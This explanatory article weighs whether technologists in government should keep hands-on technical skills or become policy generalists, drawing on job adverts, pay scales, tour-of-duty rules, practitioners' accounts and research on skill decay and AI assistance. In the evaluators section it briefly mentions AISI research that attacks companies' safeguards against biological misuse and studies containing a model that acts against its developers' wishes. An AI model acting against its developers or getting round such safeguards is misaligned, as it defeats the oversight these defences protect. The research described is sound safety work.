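# Technologists in Government: Keeping Technical Skills or Becoming Policy Generalists

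## What is the choice, and how do posts, terms and pay shape it?

Technologists in government are people who hold public jobs because of their training in engineering, computing or science. They write software for agencies, test AI models for dangerous abilities, brief ministers and members of Congress, and run teams of other specialists. They all have to decide how much working time to spend keeping their technical skills current and how much on learning law, budgets, management and how a bureaucracy works. An engineer who writes code every day for two years may leave as employable as she arrived but with little idea why her project never got a budget, while a colleague who spent those years in meetings may know why but fail a coding interview.

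Hands-on skill is the ability to do technical work oneself, such as writing software, running experiments or testing an AI model. Technical judgement is the ability to tell whether a technical claim, plan or result is sound without having produced it. An official can have technical judgement without hands-on skill. For example, someone who could no longer build a test of an AI model may still see that another person's test has too few cases to prove anything. Policy craft means knowing how governments make decisions and carry them out, including law, budgets, procurement, drafting, negotiation and politics. A policy generalist is an official whom colleagues value mainly for policy craft and who can move from one subject to another.

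### Four kinds of post

How much technical and policy skill a job needs depends first on the type of work. Builders make systems, evaluators test or research technology, advisers inform decision-makers, and managers direct other people's work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, has advertised all four kinds of job.

The security engineer described in the AI Security Institute's *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer* is a builder, whose work includes writing secure templates for cloud systems and controlling access to model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI model. The evaluators described in the institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* build "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack, and test new models before their developers release them.

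The adviser post requires different skills. For its *Strategy Lead*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted "a seasoned Whitehall operator" to lead its advice to ministers. Candidates had to grasp technical material quickly and show a deep understanding of how Whitehall works. A background in science or technology policy was only desirable, and AISI did not ask for coding skills. The *Workstream Lead*, a manager at AISI, runs a research team and sets its agenda, and needs a record of leading technical or scientific work.

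The selection tests show the difference as clearly as the duties do. Applicants for technical roles face technical interviews and take-home coding tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Candidates for strategy lead write a two-page ministerial briefing, and the institute encourages them to use AI for it. Candidates for workstream lead present a strategic vision for a line of research. Adverts describe what an employer wants when hiring, and the daily work can turn out very different.

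### The organisations

Much of the published testimony on this choice comes from people who served in, or recruit for, a handful of organisations, so it leans towards those who wanted to serve. Two of these organisations, the US Digital Service and 18F, date from 2014. The US Digital Service was a White House unit that sent small teams of engineers and designers to repair agencies' digital services. 18F, inside the General Services Administration, built software for other agencies and advised them on buying it. *Tour of Duty Hiring in the Federal Government* (Peña and Stokes, 2019), a guide written in 2016, reports that these two and a smaller scheme, the Presidential Innovation Fellows, had brought more than 450 engineers, designers, data scientists and product managers into over 25 agencies.

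In early 2025, the Trump administration eliminated 18F and turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, as FedScoop recounts. The order that renamed the Digital Service also set up a temporary organisation inside it, due to end on July 4, 2026. Advice from alumni of either body about what the work was like may still hold, but they can no longer be joined the way those alumni joined.

TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship are non-profit programmes. TechCongress places technologists in the offices of members and committees of Congress, mostly as advisers. Horizon places people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. AISI, the only British body of the five, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and sits within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had grown to around 250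 staff by the time it published *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*.

### How long a tour lasts

Many of these jobs are tours of duty, meaning government posts that last a fixed period, usually one to four years, with a return to outside work expected or possible. US law places most federal jobs in the "competitive service", where agencies advertise publicly, rank the applicants and usually hire with no end date. Agencies mostly fill tours through the "excepted service", which lets them hire outside those procedures.

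The usual legal basis is Schedule A(r), a clause that covers fellowships and exchanges with industry. It limits these appointments to four years, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Agencies typically appoint people for two years, with an extension of up to two more.

What happens when an appointment ends matters more to a career than how long it lasts. A Schedule A(r) appointment gives its holder no right to another federal job. According to *Hiring Authority*, by the Truman Foundation, which places its scholars in agencies under the same clause, an agency may not convert a fellow to another federal appointment without competition when the first one ends. Even a fellow who has done well must therefore normally compete with other applicants for a permanent post. Peña and Stokes found only a limited number of hiring authorities that allow direct conversion.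 Their example was the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which the government discontinued in 2025.

These terms encourage technologists to keep their hands-on skills. Someone who may have to find a new employer in two years, and must do so within four, has good reason to stay ready for technical interviews. The law may also bar people on fellowship appointments from supervising staff, which closes off one of the main ways to learn management. Yet even on a two-year tour, technologists need some policy skills as well as technical ones. Peña and Stokes describe Presidential Innovation Fellows who dealt only with senior leaders and had few ties to the rest of the agency. Their projects stopped when they left, because nobody had explained the value of the work to the staff who remained.

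Britain has used similar terms without the same legal rules. The AI Safety Institute (2024) advertised for senior software engineers on fixed terms of 18 to 24 months and asked recruits to commit to at least 12.

### The US Tech Force and the November 2026 bill

The largest current American scheme is the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025. It recruits mainly early-career technologists for two-year stints, and its first cohort was supposed to number 1,000. In FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), the agency's director said "just about 500" were at work on November 17. Only 10 had started by May and about 60 by June. Officials have blamed the delays on lengthy onboarding and veterans' preference rules.

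The terms follow the pattern of earlier tours. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026) sets appointments of up to two years, extendable to four in total "when program needs justify continuation", with no promise of anything afterwards. The department was recruiting software engineers, data engineers and product managers. Applicants first take a standardised technical assessment. Pay across the programme was to range from about $150,000 to $200,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump is recruiting tech personnel for government Tech Force* (2025).

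The design also assumes that many fellows will return to industry. About thirty companies agreed to support the scheme, and LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis from a legal research institute, notes that they can nominate their own employees and commit to considering former fellows for jobs. Nominees must take unpaid leave or resign to serve. Conflict-of-interest rules may make serving harder for anyone whose company shares have yet to vest, and ethics officials may have to judge those cases individually. The experienced engineering managers the programme wants from partner companies have the most money at stake.

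LawAI proposed non-competitive eligibility for fellows who would rather stay in government. This status lets a former fellow who meets the qualifications for a permanent post take it without competing against the general public. Alumni of the Peace Corps and some other federal programmes already have it, usually for one to three years. The president could grant it to Tech Force fellows by executive order. A three-year window would let someone return to industry, refresh their skills and come back.

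A House bill with a similar aim would give federal technology fellows an expedited path to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). How much it would help a fellow depends on who qualifies and how long the privilege lasts. The bill also has little time to pass, because it will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Anyone taking a Tech Force post today should expect to compete for their next one.

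### Promotion in the United States

A technologist who does win a permanent post must then consider how far they can advance while still doing technical work. Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a scale of fifteen grades. The Commerce Department appoints its Tech Force fellows at grade 14, one grade below the top. Above grade 15, the career path splits into separate tracks.

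Members of the Senior Executive Service direct an organisational unit, answer for its results and supervise its staff. The federal technical track is an alternative line of promotion that rewards expertise without requiring a move into general management. It consists of Senior Level posts, for work that ranks above grade 15 but lacks an executive's duties, and Scientific or Professional posts, for high-level research and development. Federal law gives both categories broadly the same pay range as the executive service, so an expert need not take a management job to reach senior pay. However, vacancies are hard to find because agencies have far fewer of these posts than executive ones.

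The entry test for the executive side changed in 2025. Candidates previously had to show they could lead change, lead people, get results, manage resources and build coalitions. OPM's revised criteria are commitment to the rule of law and the principles of the American founding, driving efficiency, merit and competence, leading people, and achieving results. Technical skill is included under merit and competence, but most of the other criteria concern running an organisation, so a skilled engineer who has never managed staff or money would have little to put under several of them.

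Policy posts below the executive level now carry their own risk of dismissal. A rule of February 2026 created a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career jobs that involve making or advocating policy. According to the eCFR, holders need not support the president personally, but they must faithfully implement the administration's policies and can be dismissed if they don't. The president decides which jobs go into the category. A technologist considering a move from building systems to shaping policy has reason to check whether the new post is among them.

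### Promotion and pay in the United Kingdom

The British civil service describes its technical careers in one document, the Government Digital and Data Profession Capability Framework. It lists roles such as software developer and data scientist, the skills each one needs and the level of skill expected at each stage of seniority. Departments can use it to justify paying specialists more than generalists of the same grade. *What is the Recruitment Retention Allowance (RRA)?* describes how the Home Office sets this extra pay. A panel or a senior specialist rates a recruit's skills as baseline, practitioner, expert or "guru". A baseline rating earns nothing extra, and a "guru" rating earns up to £13,700 a year.

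AISI says its roles need deep expertise in frontier AI, so it pays outside that framework. Its technical salaries combine a civil service base with a "technical talent allowance". In the security engineer advert, Level 7, the top of the scale, had a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230, so the allowance was about 53 per cent of the £145,000 total. In the more recent evaluators' advert, the Level 7 total is the same, but the base is £76,475 and the allowance is £68,525, or about 47 per cent. At the other levels of the newer scale, the allowance is between 37 and 49 per cent of pay. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base, so promotion from one to the other raises only the allowance.

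The split between base salary and allowance also affects pensions. On its careers page, the AI Security Institute offers an employer contribution of 28.97 per cent of base salary, or about £22,150 a year at Level 7. The same rate on the full £145,000 would be about £42,000. However, the Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, AISI* calculates the contribution on the whole £85,000 starting package, including the allowance, so a candidate would do well to ask whether the contribution is based on salary alone or the full package.

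Set side by side, AISI's adverts show where the money goes. They date from different months, and small gaps between them mean little.

| Post at AISI | Kind of post | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | Builder | £65,000–£145,000, by level |
| Cyber and autonomy specialist | Evaluator | £65,000–£145,000, by level |
| Strategy lead | Adviser | £54,415–£64,995 |
| Workstream lead | Manager of research | £125,000–£135,000 |
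| Technical programme manager | Manager of technical programmes | £85,000–£135,000 |
| Deputy director, talent and operations | General manager | £81,000–£117,800 |

Pay drops most sharply between technical and policy work. Researchers who move into managing research lose no pay, and even the programme manager, who plans and coordinates rather than codes, receives the technical allowance. The strategy lead's advert lists no such allowance. A Level 5 engineer's base salary of £63,165 falls within the strategy lead's pay band, but the allowance raises the engineer's total pay to at least £105,000.

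An AISI engineer who moved to a policy post would probably lose the allowance, judging by practice elsewhere in British government, though AISI's adverts and careers page do not settle the question. The Home Office's *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)* describes another supplement for digital specialists, which is paid only while they stay in a qualifying role and which the department can withdraw at any time. The Welsh Government's *Digital Data and Technology (DDaT) allowances* ties the extra money to the post and excludes it from the contract. HMRC, the tax authority, does not carry over specialist allowances when people transfer in from other departments, and it resets specialist salaries to the generalist range.

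These rules don't bind the AI Security Institute (AISI), and its own may change. Its job advert *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* was for someone to work on retention and the technical allowance, and described both as priorities for the institute's leaders. Close to half of a senior engineer's pay could be at stake, so it makes sense to get a written answer on whether the allowance would continue before accepting a policy post.

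## How much technical skill do government technology jobs use?

AISI pays its engineers far more than its policy advisers, but salaries and job adverts don't show how much engineering anyone actually does. According to *Technical governance*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, many AI policy roles need less technical expertise than people often assume. First-hand accounts mostly support that claim for advisers and contradict it for evaluators. How much technical skill builders use depends largely on their seniority and on whether a contractor writes the code. Nearly all these accounts come from people who chose to work in government, and several were recruiting for their organisations at the time.

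### Advisers

The most systematic account of advisers is *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018). Shorr interviewed ten TechCongress fellows, who spent a year in a congressional office, and seven of the senior staff who supervised them. Five of the fellows were still serving, and Shorr waited until their third month to interview them.

Shorr asked each fellow which tools they had used to influence policy. Seven had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had helped with hearings, and five had used meetings with office visitors. Three had convened or attended roundtables, and three had written internal memos or reports. Only two had worked on bills, which take longer and are harder to learn than letters. The question didn't cover any programming the fellows may have done on the side, but none of the accounts he reports includes any.

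The fellows' technical knowledge was especially useful in meetings where companies and lobbyists described what their technology could do. Some committee offices had such visitors almost constantly. A fellow who knew how the systems worked could tell whether the description was accurate, which took technical judgement rather than hands-on skill. Fellows and supervisors both valued these checks.

One fellow with long experience in policy thought people overstated the importance of technical skill. The fellow credited their success in Congress to being "an activist more than a technologist", and argued that breaking a problem into pieces an office could act on mattered more than deep expertise. In this fellow's view, a congressional office can't use most of what an engineer knows. A supervisor made a related complaint that fellows often lack a "political filter" and don't ask whether an improvement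 will get attention or matter to voters at home.

Another fellow worried about overconfidence in subjects outside his field. He had disagreed with two other TechCongress fellows on an issue he knew well, which made him more cautious about issues he knew less well. His worry is compatible with the activist's point. An adviser needs policy skills to get a letter written and signed, but an office that treats its one technologist as an expert on everything may sign a letter that is wrong.

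TechCongress commissioned the evaluation, and Shorr put suggestions about how the programme runs in a separate confidential report. He writes that the project did not focus on judging performance or looking for weaknesses, so the supervisors' praise doesn't show that a technologist helped an office more than another capable aide would have. With only ten fellows, the gap between letters and hearings isn't meaningful, but the gap between letters and bills probably reflects something about a one-year post.

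Marc Canellas had a similar experience on a different fellowship. He joined a House member's office in 2017 after a doctorate in aerospace and cognitive engineering. He writes in IEEE-USA InSight, a publication of an engineers' association, that success depended almost entirely on social skills and trustworthiness, and that the technical merits of an idea were never enough. He handled aerospace, cybersecurity, science, transport and STEM education, and at times also tax, trade, veterans, immigration and the judiciary. He says four to six people may cover all federal policy in a House office, which leaves little room for a specialist.

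Some advisers do draw directly on past engineering work. Victoria Houed, a former software engineer and product manager, was a TechCongress fellow in House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's office in 2020. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, she recalls that she and other technologists in Congress had built apps for Apple's App Store and used Amazon's cloud services. They used that experience to report on how the two companies abused their market power and to discuss which health data Covid-19 apps should collect.

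### Evaluators

Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined AISI in April 2024. He wrote about the job in his first year and again about two years after he started, as he prepared to leave. The first account, *Why I joined AISI*, describes the post as technical work motivated by policy. He spent most of his time researching safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use in given conditions. He also advised colleagues on evaluations and diplomacy.

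By the time of the second account, *Reflections on AISI*, he had become chief scientist. At first, about 80 per cent of his technical advice was "narrow", meaning safety cases, and the rest was "broad". By the end, about 80 per cent was broad, and the narrow work was on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend).

"Broad" here referred to a range of technical subjects rather than general policy work. It included the statistics of evaluations, ways of drawing out everything a model can do in a test, and forecasts of AI progress. Irving was dividing his time among most of AISI's research teams, so he needed technical judgement in more subjects than before. The percentages cover only his technical advice. He also took part in policy discussions, but he doesn't say how much time they took or how many experiments he ran himself.

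He had expected the job to be less technical than it was. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise policymakers, because most of the research he cared about seemed to need a company's computing power and access to its models. He later called this "a bad take". He found much more scope for independent research than he had expected, although some work is easier inside a company, such as research that needs full access to the inner workings of the strongest models.

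His description of AISI's research also shows why its evaluators need hands-on skill. Where companies already have defences, such as safeguards against using a model to help create biological threats, AISI researchers try to break them. When the institute began studying how to contain a model that might act against its developers' wishes, no company had such defences, so the researchers had to simulate some and then attack them. Someone who couldn't write code or run an experiment could contribute little to either task.

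The work still involves some policy. In Irving's first few days, colleagues asked him to help word the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety pledges by AI companies, to get the technical details right. But Irving was one of the institute's most senior scientists, and a junior evaluator would have less freedom to choose a mix of technical and policy work. Both of his accounts also invite readers to apply for jobs at AISI, so he had a reason to stress how interesting the research was.

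### Builders

Karman, an engineer, spent a two-year term at 18F that ended in 2017, working on Login.gov, a shared sign-in service for government websites. In *Leaving 18F*, he writes that it took him a year to conclude that the team's main product was its way of working rather than its software. The engineers developed software in the open, tested it with the people who would use it, and revised it in short cycles alongside agency staff. But the team also had to deliver great websites, Karman says, because otherwise it would have been hard to trust that the process was any good. His fellow engineers took testing and code reviews as seriously as the code itself, so hands-on skill remained part of the job.

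The US Digital Service (USDS) did less of the building itself. Its *How we work*, a recruitment page that now carries the name of the US DOGE Service, says it is "not an engineering-first organization". Maya Israni, USDS's director of engineering, said in Girl Geek X's *From Private to Public* (2023), a conference talk, that USDS had 50 or 60 engineers and data scientists and about 20 projects across a dozen agencies. Contractors often built the product, but some of her engineers wrote code. They worked with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to help create SimpleReport, which testing sites used to send Covid-19 results to public health departments. Others set an agency's technical strategy, helped it hire specialists or taught its staff better engineering practices.

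Several of these engineers described how they divided their time between code, procurement and persuasion, though none gives a breakdown in hours. Gina Maini had specialised in functional programming, a style of writing software, before she joined. In Girl Geek X's *School House Rock Didn't Prepare Us for This* (2021), a panel of serving engineers, she said that she and her colleagues added most value by helping agencies buy the right thing. A software contract could last 10 or 12 years, so a flexible one might affect a service long after the engineer had left. She said she wouldn't have wanted to do this work if someone had described it to her years earlier.

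Maini still needed her engineering background. Soon after starting on Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, she found a serious security flaw in how the agency managed user accounts. She recognised it because she had experience thinking about the security of large organisations' systems. She had to report it to a chief information officer who had never met her, and she took care to approach the agency's security staff as an ally. They fixed the flaw, and the relationships lasted for the rest of her time there.

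On the same panel, Amy Quispe described a case in which her team wrote more code because it was not allowed to change part of a system. The team was trying to keep a state's unemployment system running in 2020, when claims were overwhelming it. The engineers found that the system had to write every record to a single place, one at a time. The people in charge of that part would not let them change it, so the team built a queue in front of it that slowed requests to a rate the old mainframe could handle.

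Elizabeth Schweinsberg, a security engineer, needed the cooperation of the contractors who ran Medicare's mainframes before she could monitor the mainframes properly. The contractors were worried because some of the data they looked after was moving to cloud servers outside their control. She offered to alert them whenever someone tried to access that data from an unusual internet address, and they became more willing to give her what she needed.

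Kate Green worked on four projects at the Digital Service and led two of them. She was the main front-end developer on the first, building the part of the program that users see. But she said in Women Who Code's *Innovation and Impact*, an interview she gave while still at the Digital Service, that she had not written a lot of code in her roles there. She relied mostly on influence, teaching and relationships to get technical work started or finished, and thought her degree in education had helped. She also said that she could not have succeeded without her technical skills, that other engineers there wrote more code than she did, and that it would be hard for her to take a next job that involved a lot of coding.

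The Digital Service was using such appearances to recruit, which is some reason to discount the enthusiasm. What the engineers said about code is more credible, because telling programmers that they may spend their time on contracts would do little to attract them. Julie Meloni, another member of the 2021 panel, said that probably none of them would have joined if the pitch had included commenting on draft bills.

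Engineering skill can be useful in procurement even when the engineer builds nothing. Luke Farrell, a former product lead at the Digital Service, gives an example in Complex Systems' *Understanding government procurement, with Luke Farrell*. A contractor tells an agency that fixing a bug will take a thousand hours and cost a million dollars. Lawyers and policy staff can't easily dispute the estimate, but a software engineer can share a screen and fix the bug during the meeting.

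Farrell's own team did comparable work on Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2023, states had to start checking again whether more than 90 million people still qualified. Farrell explains in *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements* how six engineers, designers and product managers went from state to state to find out why so many eligible people were losing cover. They read the eligibility rules that the software applied, which often differed from the written policy. Some software multiplied quarterly income by 12 to get an annual figure, and some denied cover to children because their parents did not qualify. The engineers then worked with the contractors on solutions and pushed back when one said a change was impossible. Hawaii's deputy Medicaid director said the state had made one such change in two weeks with the team's help.

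Farrell and four colleagues later compared four of the states with others that had not received this help. The share of people whose cover the states renewed automatically rose by 21.6 percentage points more than elsewhere, and denials over paperwork fell by 8.3 points. Farrell was measuring the results of his own project, and the figures don't show how much the engineers contributed compared with the designers and product managers. But the team needed people who could read the code to find the errors in it.

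Early-career builders may do more hands-on work. The Digital Service generally hired senior people, whereas the U.S. Digital Corps places early-career technologists in agencies. One Digital Corps data scientist describes a day of writing database queries, fixing bugs in Python or SQL and automating a task, with check-in calls in between. The US Tech Force also recruits mainly early-career staff, so its fellows' days may be more like this data scientist's than Maini's.

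Many engineers do not learn what the job involves until they start. In the U.S. Digital Service staff profile *Marianne Bellotti*, Bellotti, an engineer who led teams there, says that everyone arrived with unrealistic expectations and that the most useful work was often unglamorous. Vinton's *What Did Civic Tech Learn in the Last Decade?* (2026) reports the same problem, based on discussions with more than 100 people who had worked in digital government. Before accepting a post, an engineer should ask whether the team or a contractor will write the code.

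### Managers

Managers of technical programmes can spend years on a question that an engineer would settle quickly. A former chief technology officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs describes an example in Reason's *I Tried To Fix Government Tech for Years. I'm Fed Up* (2025). Some of the department's websites ran on servers in mop closets, without backups, and its inspectors general had to agree before they could be moved to the cloud. One objection was that nobody could put the cloud in an evidence bag, and winning the inspectors general over took more than two years of meetings and demonstrations.

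The officer used technical judgement to decide that the change was worth two years' effort, but got it approved through persuasion. Donald Moynihan, a public policy scholar, heard much the same from leaders of the movement that brought technologists into government. In *What DOGE gets wrong about tech and government* (2025), one of them recalls an early belief that good engineers would solve problems almost by magic once inside government. They learned that being a good coder was not enough, and Moynihan concludes that working within government is a skill in itself. Research managers are a partial exception. They need policy skills too, but Irving's teams wanted his advice on statistics and experiments.

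### Which posts need less technical depth than applicants assume?

The claim from 80,000 Hours fits advisers best, since an adviser with as many subjects as Canellas could not have had deep expertise in all of them. Its guide says that a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning is often highly valued in Washington, though the holder may think it modest. 80,000 Hours still expects most people in technical governance to follow machine-learning research papers, have some programming skill and explain technical subjects to people without a technical background. The guide draws on conversations with experts and doesn't measure what applicants assume, so it can't show how much they underestimate their qualifications.

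Advisers who write detailed technical rules are an exception. In an example from the same guide, the United States restricted exports of AI chips above a certain level of performance in October 2022. Within months, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design but one specification changed to bring it below the limit. An official would have needed to know which specifications a chipmaker could change cheaply, and how much each change would reduce performance, to foresee this. 80,000 Hours names hardware and information security as areas where deep expertise is unusually valuable.

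The claim does not fit evaluators, and 80,000 Hours doesn't apply it to them. 80,000 Hours says technical governance research requires many of the same skills as AI safety research, which matches Irving's account and the coding tests AISI gives its applicants.

Builders and managers of technical programmes are harder to classify, because a job can require more technical skill than it uses day to day. Green wrote little code at the Digital Service but said she could not have done the job without her technical background. Maini spotted the Medicare flaw because she already knew how to think about security. A newcomer with a modest technical background might learn to draft a sound software contract, but would struggle to prove in a meeting that a repair the contractor priced at a million dollars takes half an hour.

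## How do technical skills fade, and how can they be kept up in government?

Maini and Green could use engineering skills at the Digital Service because they had built them before joining. How long such skills last depends on the kind of skill. Fundamentals such as statistics, algorithms and computer networking change slowly, and an engineer who understood probability in 2010 can still use it. Fluency with current tools dates fastest because the industry keeps replacing them. Technical judgement probably falls in between. It rests on fundamentals but also needs recent examples, so a good statistician who hasn't looked closely at an AI model for two years may miss new ways a test can go wrong. This ordering is inferred from several kinds of research, not measured directly.

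Skills can also become obsolete without being forgotten. Practice can keep an engineer from getting worse at Python, as they might after a year without writing it, but it can't restore demand for a skill. An engineer who used Adobe Flash every day may have been better at it than ever when employers stopped asking for it.

### Forgetting through disuse

The best numbers on forgetting come from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis that pools 1,344 results from 457 reports. Each result compares people's performance at the end of training with their performance later. People who didn't use a new skill lost half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months, both shorter than a two-year tour of duty.

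However, these are physical skills. Tatel's 2023 dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, also draws on 457 sources and counts only tasks that involve movement. It excludes multiple-choice tests and recited instructions because someone can describe a procedure without being able to carry it out. Programmers type, but the skills they forget are mostly mental. The figures also describe gains from initial training, and an engineer with ten years of practice may lose less.

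Tatel cites a closer parallel to a policy tour. D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) studied medical residents who had left clinical training for research posts. When they returned, both the residents and their supervising faculty felt that the residents had become less proficient at complex technical skills such as surgery, though the finding is based only on these impressions. Like an engineer in a minister's office, the residents were capable people who had spent a fixed period on related work.

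*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a separate meta-analysis, links greater skill decay to longer disuse and to more mentally demanding tasks, though decay on complex tasks was still modest. A programmer can therefore expect to lose some skill during a tour without coding, but the research doesn't give a rate.

### When the field moves on

In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), the economists Deming and Noray measured skill obsolescence by comparing 22.7 million American job adverts from 2007 and 2019. They called a skill new if it appeared in at least 1,000 adverts in 2019 and had been absent, or at least 20 times rarer, in 2007. In 2019, 47 per cent of adverts for computing and mathematical jobs listed at least one new skill, compared with under 20 per cent in fields such as education and law. About 16 per cent of the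 2007 computing adverts listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019.

About 41 per cent of computing and engineering jobs called for a new skill, and the share was the same for entry-level jobs as for those requiring 12 or more years of experience.

Deming and Noray explain the effect on pay with a simple model, in which a worker's earnings in year t are w × (H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − Δ)ᵗ⁻¹. Here w is the wage rate in that career, H is what the worker learned in school, a is what they learn each year on the job, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. If H is 10 and a is 1, the worker has accumulated 14 units of skill by year five. Those units are worth about 12.9 if 2 per cent of tasks change each year. If 8 per cent change, they are worth about 10, so four years of learning have only offset the loss.

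The pay data fit this pattern. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45 per cent more than other graduates early in their careers, but only 33 per cent more by age 50. This advantage shrank among people who stayed in technical jobs, so an engineer can fall behind without leaving industry.

The study is a better guide to the direction of skill change in AI work than to its speed. The job adverts it uses end in 2019, before coding agents, and they record what employers asked for rather than what workers could do. Over the study period, the share of science and technology adverts asking for machine learning or AI skills had already risen from 3.9 per cent to 20.4 per cent.

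Technologists may also find it fairly easy to replace skills in obsolete tools. Deming and Noray cite Horton and Tambe (2019), who studied what happened after Apple announced that it would stop supporting Flash. Demand for Flash soon collapsed, but the programmers' wages didn't suffer, because they quickly learned other technical skills. They were still working as programmers, however, and someone who has spent two years writing briefing papers may need longer.

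### What coding agents change

AI coding agents, which write, run and revise code with little supervision, reduce the value of writing code by hand but produce more code for people to check. If an agent can produce ten plausible fixes an hour, human review limits progress, according to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026). The paper recommends teaching people to break problems into parts, prompt agents, review their work, and judge when not to delegate.

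Review still matters because AI agents' work has flaws that a quick look may miss. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. An official who has forgotten Python's syntax has lost less than they would have a few years ago, provided they can still specify a task, check the result and explain what it means.

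Engineers used to learn to check code largely by writing it. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) asks how engineers can manage work they are forgetting how to do. Several controlled studies are relevant, but most test whether people learn something new rather than whether they keep an old skill.

The most relevant study is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), in which 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. More than half of the developers had been coding for at least seven years. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

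Developers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, against 67 per cent for those who coded by hand, and they didn't finish significantly faster. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that the gap was widest on debugging, the skill a reviewer most needs. But scores varied with how people used the assistant. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent, while the four who delegated everything averaged 39 per cent. These groups are very small and people chose their own approach, so stronger developers may have asked better questions.

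Larger trials with simpler tasks had similar results. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people on fractions and reading comprehension. In the better-controlled fractions experiment, participants who had just used AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems without it, while the others solved 77 per cent. Among the AI users, those who had asked for answers solved 65 per cent, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI got better marks on a coding task, but only 48 per cent could accurately recall a line of the code straight afterwards, compared with 85 per cent of students without AI.

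*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the trials and finds effects on unaided ability that range from clearly negative to clearly positive. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. Fan thinks the outcome probably depends on how much of the thinking people do themselves, but no trial has yet randomised that directly.

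Studies of programmers outside the laboratory fit Fan's explanation. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Among recent entrants who qualified for a contest that bans AI, those whose practice had shifted most towards AI tended to do better in the contest. Yao suggests that qualifying had already screened out the people who used AI instead of practising. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) tracked 669 developers before and after they began working with agents. They put in as much coding effort as before and did more testing, but Awan did not measure what they could have done without the agents.

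For a technologist in government, the main danger is in learning new tools. Fan points out that even experienced professionals are learners when they use an unfamiliar library. An engineer who returns to technical work after two years away will be learning in many areas at once, and will be tempted to delegate the work in all of them.

Policy staff have a similar problem with text. *The end of the civil service generalist is welcome*, a comment by Grama and Thomas for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, argues that officials need expertise in their subject to "sense-check" the output of language models. A fluent summary of AI regulation may leave out an important exemption, and an official who doesn't know the subject has no reason to look for it.

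### Ways to stay current

Six methods are available to most technologists, some much more demanding than others. Rules on security, equipment and outside work vary between agencies, so the obstacles in the table are worth asking about before accepting a post.

| Method | Main cost | What it preserves | Possible obstacle in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a post with technical output | Less time near policy decisions | Hands-on skill and judgement | Contractors may do the technical work |
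| Publishing | Weeks of writing and revision | Depth in one subject, and a public record | Clearance before publication; secret or commercial data |
| Protected weekly time | Hours taken from the main job | Fundamentals and some fluency with tools | Urgent requests; computers that block new software |
| Reproducing a recent result | Days of work, plus computing | A sense of where results are fragile | No access to suitable chips or outside AI models |
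| Reviewing colleagues' work | An hour or two a week | Technical judgement | Access limited by role or security clearance |
| Secondment or a return to industry | Months away, and lost continuity | Fluency with tools, and contacts | Conflict-of-interest rules; no promise of a job afterwards |

Technologists can best preserve their skills by choosing a post that uses them, because this takes no extra time. Someone who tests AI models, as at AISI, practises all week. Others have to make time to practise, and promotion makes that harder. Parsons, who manages a team at Ontario's privacy regulator, writes that time at work for reading "has plummeted" since the move into management. Parsons now does much of that reading in the evenings or on holiday.

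Publishing exposes work to people who have no reason to be polite about it. It can also help with the next job. Parsons says employers had often read the blog before meeting its author. The blog has been quiet since Parsons joined the regulator. Parsons doesn't say why, but anyone who relies on publishing should ask who must approve an article and how long approval takes.

Reviewing colleagues' work is probably the best use of an adviser's or manager's time, since it practises the judgement their job needs and helps the team. The reviewer has to read closely, because approving code after a glance at the summary preserves very little skill. Awan found that developers' reviews had become faster, less detailed and more permissive, including in projects without agents.

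Reproducing a result takes longer but is harder to fake. The official has to find the data, choose the settings and work out which step the paper left vague. If security rules keep AI tools off a work computer, a public dataset and a personal laptop may be enough, but official data must stay at work. Paid outside projects are riskier, particularly for a company that sells to the government or that the official helps regulate. Officials should get written advice from an ethics official before starting one.

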